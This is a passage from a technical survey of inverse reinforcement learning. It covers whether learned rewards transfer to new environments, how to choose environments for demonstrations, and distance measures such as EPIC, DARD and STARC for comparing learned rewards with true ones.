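Suppose that in the swapping example the second environment is the same as the first, except that each action has a 1% chance of producing the other action's result. The expert's preference for a then falls from i + 0.9d to i + 0.882d. The observer can still solve for d, but only from a difference of 0.018d. If she watched the expert choose 10,000 times in each environment, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.03 and the standard error of d about 1.7, so she could not tell whether the goal was worth anything. A full swap would reduce the standard error of d to about 0.017 with the same number of observations. Cao and colleagues had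 warned of the general problem, that the stability of the recovered reward depends on how well conditioned the equations are.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a case in which the recovered reward has the wrong sign. An agent moves between two rooms and gets a reward of 1 for each step in room 1. In one training environment, it lands in room 0 with probability 0.75 whatever action it takes. In the other, the probability is 0.25, except that one action in room 0 raises it by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero, but the agent has almost no influence in either environment, so an expert penalized for being in room 1 would behave almost exactly like one rewarded for it.

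In a third environment, an agent in room 0 can choose whether to stay or move to room 1, which it can never leave. An agent trained on the reversed reward stays in room 0 with probability 0.96 at every step, compared with 0.21 for an agent trained on the true reward. The reversed reward costs it 4.81 of an achievable return of about 16.2, averaged over the two starting rooms and including the entropy bonus. (The formula for this environment seems to contain a misprint, because the reported loss matches only the version described here.)

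Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank test with an angle. In each environment, the changes to the reward that don't affect the expert's behaviour form a flat subspace, which one can picture as a line through the true reward. Because the demonstrations contain noise, the observer knows only that the true reward lies in a narrow strip around this line. A second environment gives another strip, and the true reward must lie where the two overlap. The overlap is small if the strips cross at a wide angle, but long and thin if they are almost parallel.

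In more dimensions, two subspaces have several principal angles between them. The smallest is always zero here, because adding a constant to the reward changes nothing in either environment, so the relevant angle is the next smallest, θ. If each strip extends a distance w from its line, the learned reward can be as far as w/sin(θ/2) from the true one, ignoring any constant difference. That is 2w when θ is 60 degrees and about 57w when θ is 2 degrees.

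The loss in a new environment grows with the square of the distance. If the experts' own loss under the learned reward is at most ε̂ in both training environments, then an agent trained on that reward loses at most

C × ε̂ / sin²(θ/2)

in any environment with the same states and actions. The number C depends on the problem and can be enormous. For an ordinary entropy-regularized expert with γ = 0.9, it includes a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million, if the largest reward equals the temperature. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constant is large and say that the bound describes a worst case. Its practical value is in comparing pairs of environments, since few users could collect enough demonstrations to obtain a useful guarantee from it.

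The guarantee is more limited for a reward learned in one environment. The reward provably transfers to environments close to the original, meaning that the largest principal angle is small. Part of the bound in this guarantee depends only on that angle and the size of the possible rewards, so more demonstrations do not reduce that part.

A test of the theory used a grid with wind from the north in one training environment and from the east in the other. When the wind blew only 1% of the time, the two environments were almost identical. Stronger wind increased the angle and brought the learned reward closer to the true one. It also improved transfer to two new environments, one with wind from the south and one with no wind but with the effects of the actions swapped.

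### Choosing where to watch the expert

If demonstrations are hard to collect and environments are easy to rearrange, the learner can choose environments that help her learn more about the reward. *Repeated inverse reinforcement learning* by Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) studied an early version of this idea, in which a learner observes the same expert in a series of tasks. According to Cao and colleagues, that paper and an earlier one by Amin and Singh show that a learner who chooses the environments suitably can identify a state-only reward up to its scale and a constant. She has to see the expert's complete policy each time. Amin, Jiang and Singh also bounded the number of mistakes a learner makes when an adversary chooses the tasks.

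*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) uses recorded demonstrations instead of complete policies. Its learner maintains a probability distribution over possible rewards. For every available environment, it finds the policy with the smallest average loss under this distribution. The next demonstration comes from the environment where that smallest loss is largest, because that is where the current distribution is least adequate for choosing a policy.

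A maze with three goals and some lava illustrates the method. In any one maze the expert goes to the nearest goal, so repeating the demonstration never reveals the other two. The learner could move the walls between demonstrations. After two demonstrations in each of three mazes it chose itself, it had found all three goals and most of the lava, which three random mazes were not enough to reveal.

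Kleine Buening and colleagues adapted AIRL for simulated robots. In their version, all environments share one reward term g, but each has its own shaping term h, because h learns a value function, which depends on the dynamics. They changed gravity and body measurements to create 20 environments for demonstrations and another ten for testing. Every method received 50 demonstrations. The table gives the average test scores, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100. For the first three rows, they trained a new agent on the frozen reward in each test environment.

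| Method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| AIRL, random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| AIRL, one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| GAIL, copied policy | 17 | 34 | −6 | 110 |
| Behavioural cloning | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Using several environments improved the learned reward on all three robots. In the maze, more demonstrations from a single environment did not have the same effect. The benefit of choosing the environments deliberately, rather than at random, is less certain. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, random choices scored slightly higher, but the differences were no larger than the reported errors.

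Swimmer is an exception to the argument for learning rewards. Both copied policies did better than any agent trained on a learned reward, presumably because the expert's stroke still worked with a different body and different gravity. A change in dynamics tests a reward only if it also changes what the agent should do.

### How much information an environment gives

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments by a different rule and prove how fast the resulting reward improves. The learner has a fixed list of environments and a limited number of rounds. In each round it picks one environment and receives one or more demonstrations. At the end, it should have a reward r̂ with the smallest possible worst-case loss,

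max over P of [best return in P − return in P of the agent trained on r̂]

where both returns use the true reward and P runs through the environments on the list. The worst case here is over environments. In the methods from the section on harmless ambiguity, it was over the rewards that fit the data.

To measure how much a demonstration in each environment would reveal, Villin and colleagues use the curvature of the best achievable return as the reward changes. This curvature measures how strongly the expert's behaviour would respond to a small change in the reward. For a single choice between two actions, it is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the first action. The product is 0.25 if the expert chooses evenly but only about 0.01 if she picks the same action 99% of the time, so an expert who almost always picks the same action reveals little about how much better it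 is.

A reward has many parameters, so the learner measures information separately for different directions of change. An environment may provide no information about a direction, for example because the change is potential shaping or concerns a state that nobody can reach. For each direction, the learner divides the information an environment would add by the information it has already collected. The largest of these ratios is the environment's information gain. For example, if the learner has 100 units in one direction and 1 unit in another, an environment that adds 5 units in the first has a ratio of 0.05 there, while one that adds half a unit in the second has a ratio of 0.5.

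Villin and colleagues prove that the loss in an environment is at most a constant times its information gain, and that the constant is the same for all environments. The current reward might therefore fail worst in the environment with the most information left to gain, so the learner should ask for the next demonstration there.

Information depends on the expert's true reward, which the learner is still trying to find, so the method has two phases:

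1. In the round-robin phase, the learner visits all environments in turn and then estimates the reward from everything it has seen.
2. In the active phase, it uses the current estimate to calculate each environment's information gain. It requests a demonstration where the gain is largest, updates the estimate, and repeats.

For an environment that may not be on the list, the loss after n rounds with m demonstrations each is at most about

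d₁d₂/(nm) + g × B²

apart from constants and logarithms. The numbers d₁ and d₂ describe how many directions the listed environments can reveal and how noisy the demonstrations are. This first part halves if the number of demonstrations doubles, and it does not depend on how many environments are on the list. A long list only makes the round-robin phase longer.

The second part is a bias. B limits the size of the reward's parameters, and g measures how much the expert's behaviour in the new environment depends on directions that no listed environment reveals. Suppose a door is locked in every training environment. More demonstrations in those environments won't show how much the expert values the room behind it. If the door is open in a new environment, the agent has to guess. The bias is zero for environments on the list.

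The guarantee applies only after the round-robin phase has collected enough information in every direction the list can reveal. With the settings used in the experiments below, this condition would require more than ten million rounds, but the experiments ran for 100. Villin and colleagues call the condition conservative and set the length of the round-robin phase by hand. The theorem shows why the selection rule is sensible, but the evidence that the rule works with a realistic number of demonstrations comes from the experiments.

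### Results in a thousand unseen environments

Each training set contained ten environments, each with 20 states and five actions. In "uniformly diverse" sets, rewards transferred about equally badly between all pairs of environments. In "arbitrarily diverse" sets, some environments resembled each other and others were isolated. The learner received 100 demonstrations, one at a time. Villin and colleagues then tested the result in 1,000 new environments and repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds. The table gives the worst-case loss over the new environments, multiplied by 100.

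| Method | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Round-robin, then active | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin only | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| RIME, several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

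The environment design method comes from Kleine Buening and colleagues, and RIME trains a single robust policy on demonstrations from several environments. Villin and colleagues tested behavioural cloning and RIME by running each method's policy unchanged in every test environment. For the other methods, including GAIL, they trained a new policy on the learned reward in each test environment. GAIL's poor result therefore reflects its learned reward, which in theory carries no information once imitation is perfect.

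In both columns, a reward learned in one environment did worse than a policy copied from one environment. An agent trained on the learned reward could practise in each new environment, but the undetermined part of that reward was arbitrary. The true reward in these problems was a separate random number for every state and action. Actions that gave a high immediate reward in the old environment still gave it in the new one, which probably helped the copied policy. Copying might do less well in a task such as a maze, where an action matters mainly because of where it leads.

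On the uniformly diverse sets, most of the improvement came from using several environments. Visiting them in turn reduced the loss from 18.18 to 3.15, and actively selecting them reduced it slightly further, to 2.86. Even RIME, which learns no reward for later use, reached 4.91. On the arbitrarily diverse sets, visiting all ten environments equally often gave a loss of 19.59, hardly better than cloning from one environment. Active selection lowered it to 12.63 by more often visiting the most isolated environment and those whose rewards transferred well to the rest.

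Villin and colleagues also built sets of equivalent environments, in which every environment reveals the same information about the reward. All methods, including those that only copied the expert, performed about equally well across the training set. An experimenter who tested only in such environments would find no advantage in learning a reward and could not tell whether a learned reward would transfer.

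The version with the best results skips the round-robin phase, and the theorem does not cover that version. On the arbitrarily diverse sets, using round-robin for a third of the rounds raised the loss across the training environments by about 15%, and using it for every round roughly tripled the loss.

The angles between the training environments do not predict these results well. According to the paper's appendix, the relevant angle averaged 0.03 radians in the uniformly diverse sets and 0.57 in the arbitrarily diverse ones, yet rewards from the uniformly diverse sets transferred much better. This is possibly because the angle compares only two environments at a time, while ten together can resolve ambiguity in the reward that no pair can. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour had noted that their bound may be loose for more than two experts.

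### Mazes with no way to the goal

In another experiment, the learner could choose among 100 mazes on a seven-by-seven grid, each with the same three goals. About a third were unsolvable because walls blocked every goal. When the learner actively selected mazes from the start, it needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that round-robin selection reached with 100, and it often chose unsolvable mazes.

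In an unsolvable maze, where the goal is blocked, an expert with nothing to gain in any reachable square moves at random. The learner can infer that all reachable squares have the same reward, because if the squares near the goal had rewards of their own, the expert would still head for them. In a solvable maze, the learner cannot be sure of this, since an expert who walks to the goal might also be collecting small rewards along the way. Unsolvable mazes therefore help to rule out shaped rewards.

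Kleine Buening and colleagues wrote that unsolvable mazes give no information, and their selection rule tends to avoid them because no policy can do much worse than the best one there. The result from Villin and colleagues contradicts that claim for an entropy-regularized expert, but it may not carry over to people. A person in a blocked maze might stand still, search for a hidden exit or complain to the experimenter, and a learner that assumes random movement would misinterpret all three.

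### When the new environment is known in advance

In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study the case where an observer has demonstrations from only one environment but already knows where she will use the reward. They remove the ambiguity with a normalization, a convention that fixes the average reward in every state under some chosen policy. For example, one could assume that doing nothing always has a reward of zero.

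The convention supplies one number per state, exactly as many as the demonstrations leave open, so the accuracy of the learned reward depends on those numbers. In the swapping example, suppose the observer sets the rewards for b and for both later states to zero. The expert's preference for a must then come from an immediate reward of 0.9, and an agent trained on this reward keeps taking a after the swap. If the observer had assigned 1 to the goal, the agent would have switched to b. Hao and colleagues prove guarantees about estimating the normalized reward accurately, but they do not show that the normalization matches what the expert wants.

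The usual procedure estimates the reward in the old environment, freezes it and then computes a policy for the new one, so an error in the reward estimate passes directly into the policy calculation. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together, using recorded transitions from the new environment that contain no rewards. Their main finding is that part of the error from the old environment then affects the result only through its square, so an error of 0.01 contributes something on the order of 0.0001. Other errors remain, including those from limited data about the new environment. They report that experiments in a simulator of sepsis treatment agree with their theory.

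The joint calculation requires demonstrations that cover the situations the best policy will encounter in the new environment. Its estimate is also specific to that environment, which suits a hospital moving from one known patient population to another but not a developer who wants to reuse a reward later in unknown settings.

### How far the guarantees reach

All the transfer guarantees in this section concern problems with a known and mostly small set of states and actions. Villin and colleagues' method also requires the reward to be a weighted sum of known features. This did not restrict their experiments, where every state-action pair had its own feature, but a robot with continuous movements would need a much shorter list of features. They suggest using the last layer of a neural network as the features but leave this to future work. The learner must also compute a good policy in every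 environment it considers, so it needs an accurate simulator of each.

The theorems assume that the observer knows the expert's temperature, which determines how often she makes mistakes of a given severity. Assuming the wrong temperature has the same effect as multiplying the reward by a constant. Villin and colleagues show that a small error in the temperature adds a loss whose upper bound grows with the square of the error, so the bound is about four times as large for a 20% error as for a 10% error. Collecting more demonstrations does not remove this loss. The theorems do not cover experts who never make mistakes.

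The expert's reward must also be the same in every environment. This is true by construction for a program trained on a fixed reward, but a person who drives more cautiously on an unfamiliar road may have different priorities there or may be less sure of the dynamics. The methods in this section would infer a single reward to account for the change, and that reward would fit neither road.

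## Can a reward be judged without training on it?

The retraining and transfer tests require training at least one new agent for each reward. That takes time, and an agent may fail because of its training rather than the reward. A researcher who knows the true reward could instead compare it with the learned one directly. EPIC, DARD and STARC, three methods published between 2020 and 2023, each express the difference between two rewards as a single number.

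### Why subtraction misleads

Subtracting one reward from another and averaging the size of the differences doesn't reliably show whether the two lead to the same behaviour. The agent with two rooms, A and B, gets a reward of 1 for every step that starts in B. Multiplying this reward by 1,000 changes it by 999 in B but leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A reward of 0.01 in A and 0 in B differs by only 0.01 in each room from a reward of 0 in A and 0.01 in B, yet the two lead to opposite behaviour.

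Potential shaping causes the same problem. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 0 in A and 10 in B, shaping adds 9 to the reward for moving from A to B and subtracts 10 from the reward for moving back. A useful distance must be unaffected by such changes, so it must be a pseudometric, a distance that can be zero between two different functions.

### The EPIC distance

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It first converts each reward to a canonical form from which the shaping has disappeared. For each state s, let m(s) be the average reward for taking a random action in s and landing in a random state, and let M be the average of m over all states. The canonical form is

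C(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R. It also changes m(s) by −Φ(s) plus a constant, so the two terms with m undo the shaping and the last term removes what is left of the constant. For the two rooms, with all states and actions equally likely, the numbers are:

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | −0.45 |
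| A to B | 0 | 9 | 0.45 |
| B to A | 1 | −9 | −0.45 |
| B to B | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |

EPIC then samples transitions and computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical forms. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for rewards that agree up to scale, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. The two rewards in the table have a distance of 0, although the correlation between their raw numbers is −0.71.

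The random states in m(s) are drawn without regard to the dynamics, so EPIC also evaluates the rewards on moves that are impossible in the current environment. Gleave and colleagues intended this, because such moves may be possible in other environments. In the earlier example with swapped actions, the harmless version of the misleading reward depended on the state reached, while the harmful version depended on the action taken. Both would pass a retraining test in the original environment, but with uniform sampling over the four states (start, goal, other state and end), the harmless version has an EPIC distance of 0 from the true reward and the harmful one a distance of 0.63.

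### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

Regret is the return an agent loses, measured by one reward, because it follows a policy that is optimal for another. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret under a reward R is at most

16K × ‖R‖₂ × distance / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the reward. K is at least as large as the factor by which either optimal policy makes any transition more often than the sample contains it. The bound holds for any dynamics, provided the sample covers the transitions that the two policies make there.

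In practice the bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, a size of 1 and the best possible K of 1, it equals 1,600 times the distance. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound is uninformative unless the distance is below about 0.06. For uniform sampling on a grid with 100 squares and five actions, the general limit on K is 50,000, and with that K the distance would have to be below about a millionth.

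Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC's practical value in the maze from Fu and colleagues' transfer test. They learned rewards by AIRL, by regression on labelled rewards and by preference comparisons. They computed each distance on samples from a random policy, an expert and a mixture of both. Then they trained new agents on each frozen reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Returns closer to zero are better.

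| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, same maze | Return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, action-dependent | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
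| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The two AIRL rows clearly show good imitation with a poor reward. The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, which is as good as an agent trained on the true reward, but new agents trained on the same rewards failed even in the original maze. Gleave and colleagues kept the best of five AIRL runs. They used neural networks with two hidden layers as rewards, whereas Fu and colleagues had used linear functions. This difference may partly explain why state-only AIRL did worse here than in the original transfer test.

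Gleave and colleagues designed the "Mirage" reward to make the method fail. It equals the true reward except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random movement rarely reaches that spot and the expert almost never does, so the distance computed on either sample is close to zero. Only the mixture, which gets past the wall and then wanders, reaches the spot often enough for the distance to detect the difference. A low distance therefore supports a reward only on the transitions in the sample.

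Speed is the main advantage over training. A rough version of EPIC took 17 seconds to make 25 comparisons in a simpler task. Training policies for the five rewards involved, with three random seeds each, would have taken about four hours.

### Using the dynamics

A learned reward has no reliable value for a move that never occurred in its training data. For a household robot, the canonical form includes the reward for jumping from the kitchen to the bedroom in one step, and a neural network's output for that is arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore replaced EPIC's random next states with states drawn from a model of the dynamics. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, uses

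C(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S″) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S′,A,S″)]

where A is a random action, S′ is a state that A can lead to from s, and S″ is one that it can lead to from s′. The last term can still pair two states that no single action connects, but they usually lie close together.

One test required an agent to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls, and the other used the arm task Reacher. The distances in the table come from samples of random actions.

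| Reward | EPIC, balls | DARD, balls | Return, balls | EPIC, Reacher | DARD, Reacher | Return, Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Regression | 0.69 | 0.03 | 12.0 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 0.70 | 0.11 | 10.8 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 32.8 |

On Reacher, EPIC places the worse of the two learned rewards slightly closer to the true reward, while DARD ranks them correctly. But the size of a DARD distance is hard to interpret. A distance of 0.06 came with a loss of more than half the return on Reacher, while a distance of 0.11 came with no loss on the balls task. Wulfe and colleagues also found DARD unreliable where neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, because noise in the learned reward then dominates the comparison.

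DARD assumes that the agent will work under dynamics close to the model's, so it lacks EPIC's protection against new dynamics. Wulfe and colleagues also did not prove a bound on regret.

### A guarantee in both directions

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, a paper whose authors include EPIC's first author, define a family of distances with stronger guarantees for one known environment. The simplest version works in three steps:

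1. Choose any fixed reference policy, such as random actions, and compute the value V(s) of each state under it. Replace the reward for each action with its advantage, E[R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s).
2. Divide all the advantages by their overall size.
3. Measure the distance between the two resulting lists of numbers.

The advantages remove shaping. They also remove any shift of reward between an action's possible outcomes that leaves the average unchanged. A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. For any two policies where the learned reward favours π₂ over π₁, the true returns J satisfy

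J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (highest J − lowest J) × distance

with a constant U that does not depend on the rewards. Skalse and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the distance is large, some pair of policies exists for which the loss is large too. This rules out false alarms, at least in the worst case over policies.

EPIC has no such guarantee. Suppose two rewards both assign a million to one teleport that no robot can perform, but assign opposite values to everything a robot can do. If the sample includes that teleport, the EPIC distance is almost zero. The EPIC bound on regret still holds, but only because it includes the size of the reward, which the teleport makes enormous.

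STARC's precision comes from tying the distance to particular dynamics, as the swapped actions show. (The STARC distances here use a scale from 0 to 1.)

| Version of the misleading reward | EPIC | STARC, original dynamics | STARC, actions swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attached to the state reached | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attached to the actions | 0.63 | 0 | 1 |

STARC gives the exact answer in each environment, but its value of zero in the original environment does not show how the reward will perform in the other. EPIC's 0.63 is a more useful warning for a developer who does not know where the reward will be used, although it does not predict the loss in any particular environment.

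Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.86 for STARC and 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. STARC worked less well when it was estimated from samples in a continuous environment. On Reacher, where the scale runs from 0 to 2, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90, when it should have been 0. The estimated distance was 1.26 for a reward with a second, false target and 1.38 for a random reward. These estimates rank the three rewards correctly, but a researcher who measured 1.1 for a learned reward could not tell whether anything was wrong with it.

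### The constant that cancels

EPIC removes something else besides shaping and scale. If every reward rises by a constant c, then R, m and M all rise by c, and the canonical form changes by

c + γc − c − γc = 0

Gleave and colleagues list a reward plus a constant as equivalent to the original, which is correct for the endless episodes they assume. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) also describes EPIC's invariance to such shifts as policy-preserving. But when an agent can end the episode, the constant acts as a survival bonus or penalty and can change which policy is optimal.

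Suppose that in every posture half of a robot's possible strides are good and half are bad, and that a fall ends the episode. One reward gives 1.5 for a good stride and 0.5 for a bad one, and another gives −0.5 for a good stride and −1.5 for a bad one. The two differ by 2 at every step, so their EPIC distance is 0. Yet an agent trained on the first will stay up as long as it can, while an agent trained on the second will fall at once.

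Adding an absorbing state with a reward of zero repairs this in principle. The difference between the rewards is then no longer the same everywhere, since it is 2 before the fall and 0 after it. With γ = 0.99, the canonical form of the first reward is lower by 0.99 for steps that end in a fall, and that of the second is higher by 0.99. How much this affects the distance depends on q, the share of sampled steps that end in a fall. If falls are equally common after good and bad strides, the distance is

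√(v / (0.25 + v)), where v = 0.99² × q(1 − q)

| Share of sampled steps that end in a fall | EPIC distance |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.06 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.19 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.70 |

When a sample has one fall in a thousand steps, two rewards that lead to opposite behaviour are about as close to each other as the true reward and the preference-based reward were in the maze, where the preference-based reward trained new agents well. The repair therefore needs a sample with many endings, but most samples from a competent walker contain few.

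STARC handles the case better, provided the description of the environment includes the absorbing state. Its advantages include all the later reward the robot misses by falling. If the reference policy would have kept the robot upright for another 50 steps, a fall lowers the return by about 39 under the first reward and raises it by about 39 under the second. That effect outweighs the differences between strides even if only one step in a hundred ends in a fall.

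Both repairs also require the training code to handle the end of an episode the same way the comparison does. If a learned reward is too low by 2 in every state, including the absorbing state, both distances will correctly be zero. But if the code stops adding up rewards when the agent falls, the agent never receives the absorbing state's negative reward, so it learns to fall.

### Low error on the data

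Developers more often check a reward model by its average error on examples it was not trained on. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error, however small, some data distributions allow high regret. They attribute this mismatch mainly to distribution shift, since an agent that optimizes the learned reward makes different transitions from those in the data.

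For example, a reward might be exact except on one kind of transition, which makes up one in 10,000 of the examples and is scored 10 too high. The average error is only 0.001, but an agent that can repeat this transition at every step will do so, even if the transition truly earns 0 and the best behaviour earns 1 per step. With those true rewards, an overestimate of just over 1 is enough to mislead the agent, so only an average error below 0.0001 would rule the failure out. The rarer the transition, the lower the average error has to be, and if the transition is missing from the data, no average error is low enough. McKinney and colleagues' false rewards in the unvisited room were of this last kind.

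### When nobody knows the true reward

All these checks compare a learned reward with the true one, or with labels derived from it. This works for a benchmark, where the experimenter wrote the true reward, but people learn rewards mainly for tasks where they cannot write one down. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) points out that EPIC alone gives little insight into a reward's accuracy for such tasks.

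Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distances among rewards learned by different methods or from different data, and trusting rewards more when they fall in large clusters. But agreement is weak evidence if the methods share a source of error. Several algorithms given the same demonstrations from one environment could learn rewards that cluster tightly around the short-sighted reward from earlier sections.

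Michaud and colleagues tried to interpret learned rewards using saliency maps, which show how strongly the output responds to each part of the input. They then tested their guesses on handmade images. Their networks had learned from true reward labels, so the conditions were easier than in IRL.

One network learned the reward for a grid where an agent gets 1 for moving onto a goal square, which covers the goal. The map showed that the network hardly used the image from before the move, although the true rule needs that image to locate the goal. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network output 0 if a goal was visible after the move and 1 if not. When they deleted the goal from the image, the output was close to 1 even though the agent hadn't reached a goal, and when many goals were visible, the output was negative.

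On the original grid this rule gives the right answers, because the agent hides the goal by standing on it. Agents trained on it also learned good policies on a grid with two goals, even though its outputs there were wrong everywhere. Reaching a goal still gave slightly more reward than not reaching one. Michaud and colleagues note that the rule would fail if the grid contained an object that removes every goal when touched, because an agent trained on this reward would head for that object.

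In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the network's output depended on the score display, which changes when the player earns a point. After Michaud and colleagues removed the display, the output became much noisier, but a policy trained on that output still scored 540, compared with 712 with the display. Training on the true reward gave 934 without the display and 1,746 with it.

Inspection revealed flaws that would have stayed hidden in the original environment, but it did not predict which of them would matter to a new agent. A saliency map shows every change in output the same way, including a change of scale that has no effect on behaviour. Michaud and colleagues warn that the methods can give "a false sense of security", because they may reveal a problem but cannot guarantee that there is none.
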